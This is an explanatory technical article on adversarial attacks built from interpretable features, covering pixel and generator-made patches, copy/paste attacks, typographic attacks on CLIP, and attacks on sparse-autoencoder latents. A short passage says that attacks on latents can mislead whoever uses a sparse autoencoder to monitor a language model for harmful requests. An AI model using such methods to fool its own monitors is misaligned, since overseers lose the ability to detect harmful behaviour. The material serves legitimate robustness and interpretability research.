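# Adversarial attacks built from a model's interpretable features

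## Adversarial examples, feature directions and dictionaries

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong although a person would not. The best-known cases come from image classification. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version, often with high confidence. Attackers can fool language models in a similar way by swapping or adding tokens, the words and word fragments that these models read.

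Most attacks search directly over pixel values or tokens, and the result usually looks like noise or gibberish. A feature-level attack uses something a person can describe. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues tried to make ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, mistake bees for flies. A patch optimised pixel by pixel showed dense, fine patterns with no recognisable object, while one made with an image generator showed coloured circles that suggested a traffic light. So the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

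Attacks built from interpretable features might carry over to new situations better than noise does, because an object like a traffic light stays recognizable when the background, angle or lighting changes. They might also help an engineer find what is wrong with the target model (the model under attack). Neither benefit is guaranteed, and "carry over" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

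### Pixel attacks and patches

The usual formal definition replaces human judgement with a distance. In the version given in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), the attacker may pick any image within a distance ε of the original. The attack succeeds if the classifier's label changes (an untargeted attack) or becomes a label the attacker chose beforehand (a targeted attack). The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value. In their image experiments, Stevinson and colleagues used limits as low as 2/255, or two steps on the brightness scale of ordinary image files, which is too small a change to make a truck look like a car to a person.

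Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search inside that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it. Starting from the image $x$ with its correct label $y$, the attacker repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

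$L$ is the loss, which grows as the model with weights $\theta$ does worse on the correct label. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the image to the permitted set $x+\mathcal{S}$ by reducing any pixel change that is too large. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, called white-box access.

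Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much worse failures than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for testing defences. However, PGD does not explain the failures it finds. Casper and colleagues note that pixel perturbations mostly look like random or mildly textured noise, so researchers can learn little from them beyond the fact that the model failed.

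An adversarial patch is allowed to be visible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced a small region of an image with pixels that could take any value. They pasted the patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusted it to raise the average score of a chosen class. The finished patch is therefore a universal attack, meaning that one perturbation works on many inputs. A classifier called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

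Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch works because a classifier that must give one label per image has to learn which item stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object. A photograph of a toaster, pasted in the same way, was far less effective than the optimised patches. Although the patch is visible, it is still a pixel-level attack because the search does not require the pattern to be describable.

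### Feature directions and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. One can treat that list as a point, or vector, in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has numbers. A feature direction is a direction in this space that stands for one property of the input, such as "is in French" or "contains a dog". Moving further along the direction corresponds to more of the property. On this picture the activation vector $h$ is approximately a weighted sum,

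$$h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model: subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, admit that "feature" is hard to define. They consider restricting the word to properties that people understand, but decide against it because a network may well use properties that nobody has named. This matters for feature-level attacks, which by definition reach only the part of a model that people can describe.

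A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the conditions for superposition are common. The classifier ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096.

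Overlap has a cost. To read the value of feature $j$ from the activations, one projects them onto its direction. If every direction has length one, the result is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes to the reading in proportion to its overlap with $v_j$. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −½. If only the first is active, with value 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, removes the error completely. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish that input from one with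 no active features.

In a large layer, each overlap can be tiny. A bound that Shi and colleagues quote implies that among 1,000 directions in 512 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.03. An overlap that small is harmless alone, but many can add up. Twenty features at half strength, each overlapping the target by 0.1, contribute as much to the reading as the target feature itself at full strength. This rarely happens with ordinary inputs, because most features are absent from any one input, but an attacker can arrange it on purpose. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and treat superposition as a main cause of adversarial examples.

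Superposition is also one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but it isn't the only one. Shi and colleagues show that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes two neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other. A neuron shared by two concepts can still be a weakness, but it doesn't prove that their directions overlap.

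### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher a list of feature directions; they have to come from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. In the notation of Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, it has two steps:

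$$z = \phi(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is the value of one unit, called a latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds the results to give $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. Training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while limiting how many latents are active or how large their values are. People or language models then label each latent from the inputs that activate it most.

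The function $\phi$ determines which latents are active, and three versions are common. Suppose the encoder's raw values for four latents are 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 2.1.

- ReLU keeps every positive value, here 3.0, 0.4 and 2.1. Sparsity comes from a penalty on large values during training, which has the side effect of shrinking the latents that ought to be active.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values. With $k = 2$ these are 3.0 and 2.1.
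- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes only values above it, unchanged. With every threshold at 2.5, only 3.0 survives.

All three have a threshold at which a latent switches on or off, and an attacker only needs to push a value across it. With TopK, an attacker can also switch off a latent without changing its raw value, by raising other latents.

A latent's label can also be wrong or incomplete without an attack. Shi and colleagues describe a latent that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a more specific latent activates on that word instead. Since a latent is an estimate of a feature, a successful attack on one may expose a fault in the dictionary, the underlying model, or both.

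### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks trained on images and their captions from the web. One turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for text. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP can therefore do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without training on labelled examples of them. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. The user can change the classes by typing new ones, so an attacker may not know which classes CLIP will choose between.

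### Where the change is made and what it is aimed at

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack by its goal, the changes the attacker can make and what the attacker knows. In a feature-level attack, the goal is to affect either the model's output or a latent, and the attacker makes the change either in the input or inside the model. Building an attack often requires far more access than using one, so the access needed for each should be described separately.

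| Change | Aim | Example | Access to build it | Access to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the input | Output | A patch made with an image generator | The model's weights, or those of similar models | Submitting an image, or placing an object in front of a camera |
| In the input | Output | A copy/paste attack: one natural image pasted into another | A person's hypothesis about the model, often drawn from its internals | Submitting an image |
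| In the input | Latent | Swapping one token to switch a latent on or off | The weights of the model and of the SAE | Submitting text |
| Inside the model | Output | Steering: pushing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs | The model's activations and a direction | Control of the model on every run |

Li and colleagues argue for attacking the input because an adversary can alter text far more easily than activations. Someone able to edit activations already controls the machine the model runs on and has other ways to make the model misbehave. Steering is also not strictly an adversarial example, because it leaves the input unchanged. It is mainly of interest as a test of whether a direction affects what the model does.

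Unlike an attack on the output, an attack on a latent misleads whoever relies on the SAE, for instance to monitor a language model for harmful requests. The model's answer may stay the same.

### Four meanings of transfer

An attack transfers if it succeeds outside the setting in which the attacker made it. "Transfer" covers four different results, so a claim that an attack transfers means little unless the reader knows which result is meant.

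Brown and colleagues tested how well their patches transfer to new inputs. For each patch size, they used 400 randomly chosen test images and put the patch in a random place each time. A PGD perturbation fitted to one photograph is not guaranteed to work on another.

**Use in the physical world.** A printed patch has to work despite changes introduced by the printer, camera, lighting and viewing angle. The toaster sticker did so. Searching over many rotations and sizes when designing a patch helps with some of these changes, but not with colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

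**From synthetic features to natural objects.** An example of this transfer is going from coloured circles in a generated patch to a photograph of a traffic light. It is almost exclusive to feature-level attacks, because a noise pattern doesn't resemble any object a person could look for. It also depends on a person's guess about which part of the pattern matters.

In computer security, transfer usually means that an attack built on one model also works on others, so the attacker doesn't need the target's weights. Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. Mądry and colleagues measured transfer to models they had trained to resist attack, and found attacks much less effective without access to the weights. Their model for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks with full access and 64% against attacks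 without direct access to the model. For handwritten digits the figures were 89% and 95%.

These difficulties can add up. Brown and colleagues tested their printed patch on a commercial image-recognition app, which meant both a new model and a physical scene, and the patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The fourth meaning also needs care when applied to attacks on latents. Li and colleagues observe that the latents of two language models stand for different concepts, so one can compare only the overall disturbance to each set of latents.

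### Tests of diagnostic value

An attack has diagnostic value if it lets a person state a weakness of the model and correctly predict new failures. A plausible explanation of an attack is easy to produce but may be wrong. Casper and colleagues note that the part of their own patches a person can describe may fool the network, or a hidden motif in the same pixels may do so.

One way to test a supposed weakness is to write it down as a prediction ("a bee with coloured balls looks like a fly"), find natural inputs that fit the description and played no part in the search, and run the model on them. A hidden motif in the original inputs would not carry over to the new ones. The test is weaker when the researcher tries many objects and reports only the ones that worked, so the number of attempts matters as much as the best result. Shi and colleagues rank evidence about features on a six-step scale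 and put this kind of prediction at the top, one step above showing that an intervention on a feature, such as steering, changes the model's behaviour.

Another way to test a tool is to plant the fault. The experimenter trains a model to give a chosen wrong output whenever a chosen trigger appears (a trojan), then asks people to find the trigger using the tool. This gives the test a known right answer, which natural failures lack, but a planted fault may be cleaner, and so easier to find, than those a model picks up in ordinary training. Shi and colleagues report another experiment with known answers, in which researchers generated activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs on them. JumpReLU SAEs accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the activations but closely matched only 3 of the directions, while TopK SAEs matched 99.9% of them.

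Finally, the method should beat a baseline that ignores the model's internals. For a patch, the baseline can be a photograph of the target class, like Brown and colleagues' toaster. For text, it can be a harmless edit. Li and colleagues had a language model swap one word for a synonym and found that this displaced roughly 30% of a text's most active latents. An attack on the whole set of latents must displace more than that to count as evidence of a special weakness.

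A direction that people can label is not necessarily one that the model uses. Shi and colleagues recount a study of the language model BERT in which annotators looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. A label can therefore explain an attack built on it only if the attack produces failures that random directions or randomly chosen objects do not.

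## Natural images that fool a classifier, chosen by reading its neurons

Researchers designed the first copy/paste attacks by hand. They studied what a network's neurons respond to, guessed which everyday object would confuse the network, and pasted a picture of that object into a photograph. Three projects between 2019 and 2022 did this, each describing neurons in a different way. A related attack on CLIP uses only a written word.

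### A map of averaged activations

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped what the classifier InceptionV1 had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of an image, so each patch has its own activation vector. The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and kept the vector of one random patch from each. They used the UMAP algorithm to place the vectors on a plane, with similar ones close together, then divided the plane into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. To visualize each average, they adjusted an image step by step until it produced similar activations. The result is an atlas of small synthetic pictures, with animal heads in one region and lettering in another.

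They also estimated how much each vector $h$ supports a class $c$:

$$h \cdot \nabla_h\,\mathrm{logit}_c$$

The logit is the raw score of a class, before the network converts scores to percentages. Its gradient gives the rate at which the score rises with each neuron's activation, and multiplying that rate by the activation gives the neuron's approximate contribution to the score. Carter and colleagues could use these contributions to sort the pictures by which of two similar classes they contributed to more.

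According to the article *Shark or Baseball?*, researchers comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" noticed that one picture on the shark side, which might have shown a shark's jaws, also resembled a baseball. The class this picture supported most was "baseball". The researchers concluded that the network used one detector both for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Only the "great white shark" label was clearly wrong, since the edited photograph did contain a baseball.

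Two more attacks came from the same kind of comparison. One feature that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" was round, shiny and metallic, and also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks, so the researchers added a locomotive to a snorkelling photograph. Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan", so they added noodles to a frying pan. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* treats this as a different kind of fault, because noodles don't look like a wok. They often appear with one, and the network had learned to rely on that correlation.

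Carter and colleagues then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of the class under attack. The patches produced the intended label in about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 if the researchers could choose the best corner and size. OpenAI reports success rates of 45% for noodles and up to 93% for some patches that exploit a shared detector. These tests measure how well the patches transfer to new inputs, so they are more informative than the single whale example.

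The researchers also compared each object with a patch of random noise, to check whether the objects worked only by covering up the original subject. That comparison doesn't show that the atlas helped, and ordinary objects chosen without looking at the network would be a better baseline for that. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that optimised adversarial patches work far more reliably than these objects, that the method yields no attack for some pairs of classes, and that they had tested only one model.

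### Logical formulas for single neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced the name "copy-paste" in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* to distinguish their attacks from imperceptible perturbations. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes such as corridors and streets. They described the neurons using a second set of images with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts and colours.

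For each neuron, they marked the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared this region $M$ with the region $C$ covered by a concept. The score is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

The score is 1 when the regions match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The search keeps the ten best descriptions, extends each with another concept using AND, OR and NOT, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A longer formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields scored 0.17.

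Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. To turn such a neuron into an attack, they looked at the weights connecting it to the classes. If a neuron strongly supports a class, and its formula includes something that has no business supporting that class, then adding that thing to a photograph should push the prediction toward the class. They gave several examples:

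- A neuron that supports "clean room", a dust-free room for laboratory or factory work, also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed "corridor" to "clean room".
- Another neuron has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". What these share is vertical rails, for which the image set had no label. Pasting a cradle into a street produced "fire escape".
- Pasting washing machines into a forest path produced "viaduct", and at some sizes and positions a different wrong class, such as "aqueduct".
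- A neuron that supports "swimming hole" responds to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Turning the water blue changed the answer to "grotto". This attack recolours the scene and pastes nothing.

They then moved and resized the pasted objects. Very small ones usually had no effect. Above that size, the igloo worked quite reliably, but the cradle was less reliable.

Some of the attacks also transferred to three other networks, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. Blue water made several of the four networks predict "grotto", but the igloo attack did not transfer in this way. Mu and Andreas took the first result as a sign of bias in the training data, which all four networks shared, and the second as a quirk of one model. Checking whether an attack transfers is therefore useful for diagnosis, because an engineer would fix a bias in the data differently from a quirk in one network.

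The method also worked on text. Mu and Andreas examined a model that decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the model toward "contradiction". Their example paired a first sentence about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen with a second about the ladies cooking. When they changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction". The correct answer was "neither", since someone else might also be cooking.

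However, the formulas describe the neurons only roughly. Lengthening them from one concept to ten raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Two regions of equal size get that score when they share about 18% of their area. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) add in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the formulas cover only a neuron's highest activations. If pasting in an igloo fools the network, that is therefore good evidence that igloos push it toward "clean room", but weak evidence that the formula describes the neuron well.

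### Descriptions in ordinary language

A formula can contain only concepts that somebody has already labelled. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list with free text. Their method, MILAN, represents each neuron by the regions that activate it most in 15 images. The researchers showed such sets for about 20,000 neurons to people, three per neuron, who wrote down what the regions had in common. From these 60,000 descriptions they trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to write description $d$ for the set $E$, and another to estimate how likely $d$ is for any neuron at all. MILAN chooses the description with the highest score:

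$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The second term, with weight $\lambda = 0.2$, penalises vague phrases that would suit almost any neuron. MILAN still made mistakes, such as labelling a neuron "noodle dishes" when a person had described it as yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. *CoSy* (2024), an evaluation of such methods, notes that MILAN needs a curated set of human descriptions, which limits it on tasks beyond that set.

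Hernandez and colleagues suspected that neurons whose descriptions contain very dissimilar words make a classifier easier to fool. They picked one such neuron from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Its description mentioned animals and vehicles, and it strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They chose three photographs containing neither animals nor vehicles and pasted in objects that the neuron detects. When they added a military vehicle, the classifier predicted "amphibian", which they described as an animal class completely unrelated to the pasted object.

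This example doesn't support their conclusion. In ImageNet, "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle, and frogs and salamanders have separate classes. The network confused one kind of military vehicle with another, an ordinary mistake that can happen without a neuron linking vehicles to animals.

### Evidence from hand-picked objects

Other baseballs should also push other whales toward "great white shark", a prediction that anyone can check and that a noise pattern wouldn't give us. The photographer who took the baseball picture wasn't trying to fool InceptionV1, so a hidden motif is an unlikely explanation.

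But the published examples are a weak test of such predictions. None of the three papers gives the number of objects its researchers tried and discarded, so nobody can calculate how often a description leads to a working attack. Carter and colleagues measured success over many photographs, but only for patches they had already selected. Mu and Andreas illustrated each attack on a single scene, and Hernandez and colleagues used one neuron and three photographs.

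Many of the errors were also between closely related classes. A grey whale and a great white shark both appear as a dark shape in water, and a frying pan is similar to a wok, so a small amount of false evidence can change the prediction. The errors involving the igloo in the corridor and the washing machines on the forest path were between less similar classes.

Finally, a researcher chose each object. Even with a formula of ten concepts, the researcher had to decide which concept to use, which photograph of it to paste, and where. The success of an attack therefore depended partly on the researcher's judgement, and later work automated the search for natural patches partly to remove this dependence.

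### A written label that changes CLIP's answer

Many images on the web contain writing, and Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it had learned to read and proposed attacking it with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) carried out the attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and looked for the neurons that made it work.

CLIP has neurons that respond to a subject in several forms. One responds to spiders, to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". Later stages of the network receive only the neuron's activation, so a written word can count as evidence that the thing is present. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog can therefore make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

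To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues overlaid a word eight times on each photograph, always in the same positions. With "iPod" written over a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. With "pizza" written over a chihuahua, it gave "pizza" 83.7%, while "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. The chihuahua was an easy target, because CLIP had divided its confidence among several breeds before the attack. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 74.2% of which CLIP had classified correctly without added text, success varied widely:

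| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success | How the researchers found the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% | Reading neurons |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% | Searching class names |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% | Reading neurons |
| Piggy bank | Three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% | Reading neurons |

The last column helps show how much interpretation contributed. Goh and colleagues found the attacks for "iPod", "pizza", "rifle" and several other classes by trying short class names, without looking at any neurons. Writing the name of the wrong class is an obvious attack once someone knows that CLIP responds to text in images. The neurons were more useful for finding words that are not class names, such as "meow", and for explaining why the attack works.

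The attack also works in the physical world, with pen and paper. In the best-known case, the researchers taped a note reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP's confidence in this wrong answer was higher than in its answer for the plain apple. Goh and colleagues called their best results, at 97% success, competitive with those of Brown and colleagues' adversarial patches, though the two were tested on different models. *Pixels still beat text* tested both text and pixel-level attacks on CLIP itself, using photographs from CIFAR-10, and favoured the pixel-level attacks. It found that small pixel changes that switched one class to another were very easy to produce.

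Hernandez and colleagues created a weakness similar to typographic attacks in a ResNet-18 that had never seen a caption, although Goh and colleagues had written that such attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. Hernandez's group trained the network on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training photographs. It scored 69.9% on test photographs without misleading text, but only 58.8% when each carried a randomly chosen name. According to MILAN's descriptions, 300 of 1,024 neurons responded to text, and deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. As a control, the researchers ranked all the neurons by the same measure of importance and deleted them in that order, ignoring the descriptions, which raised accuracy by less than 1 point. The descriptions therefore helped find the fault, which is better evidence for MILAN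 than the pasted vehicle. Later work weakens typographic attacks in CLIP by editing the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

CLIP fails partly because of the options it is given. If they include "apple" and "iPod" but nothing like "an apple with a note saying iPod", no option describes the whole picture. Better-worded options reduce the errors considerably, so CLIP's vector for the image contains information about both the fruit and the note.

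Newer vision-language models connect an image encoder to a large language model and can answer questions about a picture. They remain vulnerable to typographic attacks, especially when the image encoder is itself easy to fool with them. A larger language model makes the attacks less effective and improves the system's understanding of text in images, so being able to read doesn't by itself make a model vulnerable. Handwritten labels and text added by computer affect these models similarly.

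## Adversarial patches made by perturbing an image generator

In the hand-built attacks, a person had to guess which object would confuse a classifier. A later method uses an optimiser for most of this search. The optimiser changes the internal activations of an image generator until the generated image fools the target model. A person looks at the image, names what it seems to show, and tests that interpretation with ordinary photographs. Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman first described the method in *One Thing to Fool Them All* (2021). Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined them for the final version, *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2022. They changed some tests between drafts, and a few of those changes affect how strong the evidence is.

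### Why a generator draws things people can name

The generator is BigGAN, one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from photographs. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet and also takes a class, such as "beagle", as an input. Its early layers produce a coarse grid of activations, which later layers turn into outlines, textures and finally pixels.

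An attacker who works on pixels can change each one without regard to its neighbours, so the search settles on whatever fine pattern raises the target score. With BigGAN, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the generator activations in one layer and leaves the remaining layers alone. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each generator activation on each pixel. A small $\delta$ then changes the picture by about

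$$\Delta x \approx J\delta,$$

so the attacker can reach only those changes that the remaining layers can draw. Since these layers learned to draw ImageNet photographs, the changes tend to be stripes, fur, curved edges or whole objects.

Experiments on other generators support this explanation. *GAN Dissection* (2018) compared each generator unit's activation map with the regions of the picture that showed a given kind of object, and found, for example, units whose maps closely matched the trees. This is only a correlation, but *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) adds experiments that switched units off and on. Removing 20 tree units erased more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact, while activating 20 door units added doors to buildings. *GAN Dissection* used Progressive GANs, an older design, so its results apply to BigGAN only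 by analogy.

These directions belong to the generator, not to a dictionary learned from ResNet50's activations, which would list properties that ResNet50 itself computes. ResNet50 only supplies the gradients that the optimiser uses to perturb BigGAN, so the attack can expose a weakness before anyone has interpreted the classifier's neurons. But it can find only weaknesses triggered by images that BigGAN can generate, and it does not show which part of ResNet50 is responsible.

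### Patch, region and generalized patch attacks

Casper and colleagues used the generator in three main ways.

- **Patch.** BigGAN draws a square picture, which the attacker pastes over one sixteenth of a photograph.
- **Region.** The attacker starts from an image that BigGAN has generated, selects a square of the activation grid in one layer, and replaces everything in that square with learned values. The later layers then redraw the picture. BigGAN's self-attention lets distant parts of the picture affect one another, so the visible change isn't square.
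- **Generalized patch.** The attacker makes a region attack, subtracts the original picture from the altered one, blurs the differences, and keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most. This gives a cut-out of any shape, which the attacker can paste into a photograph.

The region attack works inside pictures that BigGAN generated. In one example, it made a classifier label a generated limousine a "bow tie" with 90% confidence. Patches and generalized patches are more useful against real systems because an attacker can add them to photographs, and can also print patches on a sheet.

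An appendix describes a fourth version, which changes a quarter of a layer's channels across the whole image. This alters textures everywhere, somewhat like changing only the red values of a photograph. The researchers found it very easy to make a perturbation for a single image, but difficult to make one that worked on all images. They settled for perturbations that worked on generated images of one class.

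### The two parts of the loss

For all of these attacks, the optimiser looks for the perturbation with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[-\log p_C(\tilde{y}\mid a) + R(a)\big], \qquad a = A(x,\delta,t,l)$$

The function $A$ builds the altered image $a$ from a source image $x$, the perturbation $\delta$, a transformation $t$ and a position $l$. The target classifier $C$ assigns the target class $\tilde{y}$ the probability $p_C(\tilde{y}\mid a)$. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

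The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws, and each of the three draws makes the attack more robust in a different way:

- Drawing many source images makes the attack universal. If the attacker draws only bees, the perturbation needs to work only on bees.
- Drawing transformations prepares a patch for the printer and camera. The researchers varied its colours, blurred it, added noise, rotated it and changed its perspective. For region attacks and generalized patches, they used only blurring and horizontal flips.
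- Drawing positions makes a patch work wherever someone puts it. A region attack needs no such draw, because its position is fixed.

The second part of the loss, $R$, makes the patch look like an object other than the target class. It has three disguise terms, with weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$:

$$R(a) = -\lambda_1 \log p_D(\text{real}\mid q) + \lambda_2\, H\big(C'(q)\big) + \lambda_3 \log p_{C'}(\tilde{y}\mid q), \qquad q = P(a)$$

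$P$ cuts the patch $q$ out of the altered image $a$ and resizes it, so that two other networks can process it without the rest of the image. The first term is low when BigGAN's discriminator $D$ classifies the patch as a real picture. The second is the entropy of the label probabilities from a separate classifier $C'$. Entropy is zero when $C'$ assigns all the probability to one class and about 6.9 when it assigns equal probability to all 1,000, so this term favours a patch that looks like one particular thing. The third term falls as $C'$ assigns less probability to the target class. Nobody chooses the disguise in advance, so the optimiser might produce a beer bottle for one patch and a padlock for another.

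If $C'$ were easy to fool, it would be a poor test of a patch's disguise, because noise could make it classify the patch as an owl. Casper and colleagues used two ResNet50 networks for $C'$ that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, and found that this made the patches easier to recognise.

They also penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels $p_{i,j}$:

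$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} |p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j}| + |p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j}|$$

Grainy patterns have a high total variation and smooth areas a low one, so the penalty discourages the noise that pixel attacks usually produce.

The revised draft, *One Thing to Fool them All* (2022), gives an example of a finished patch. ResNet50 correctly labelled a photograph of jeans with 98% confidence. It labelled the patch, which looks like an owl, "great grey owl" with 81% confidence. When the researchers printed the patch and photographed it next to the jeans, ResNet50 labelled the photograph "loggerhead turtle" with 93% confidence.

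The patch is well disguised, but it does little to diagnose the classifier's error. Describing it as "an owl" doesn't explain why the network classifies the image as a turtle, and gives no reason to expect that pasting a real owl into a photograph would have the same effect. Visible resemblance to the target class might have been a clue, but the third disguise term penalises it. Casper and colleagues therefore left out the disguise terms when they wanted to learn about the classifier.

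### Comparison with pixel patches

The first draft compared 200 generator patches with 200 patches made by optimising pixels, following Brown and colleagues. On average, the generator patches were better at fooling ResNet50 and looked more like a recognisable class. The second result was unsurprising, because the researchers measured it with a network they had also used to train the patches. In the revision, they measured it with a separate network, Inception-v3.

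They also took the method apart to find out which components mattered. The final version compares seven variants:

- the full method, with the generator and all three disguise terms
- the same method without the generator, so that the optimiser changes pixels
- three variants that each omit one disguise term
- the generator with no disguise terms
- pixels with no disguise terms, as in Brown and colleagues' method.

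All the variants used the same transformations, and every patch started as a BigGAN image, so a pixel patch could still faintly resemble an object under its noise. The researchers collected 250 successfully disguised patches from each variant and averaged each patch's effect over 100 source images.

As measured by Inception-v3, the most realistic patches came from the full method and from the variant without the discriminator term. In the January 2022 comparison of six variants, the full method was as good as or better than every other variant at both fooling and disguise, except the one without the discriminator, which was somewhat better at disguise but somewhat worse at fooling. Results varied a lot within every variant, partly because the researchers chose the target classes at random. Casper and colleagues advise always running several trials with their released code.

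Another baseline, a photograph of the target class pasted in at the same size, gave a mean confidence of only 0.0024, little more than the 0.001 from an even guess among 1,000 classes. This agrees with what Brown and colleagues found with a real picture of a toaster. The generated patches therefore contain something that affects the classifier far more strongly than an ordinary picture of the target does, and describing a patch by the object it resembles may leave that out.

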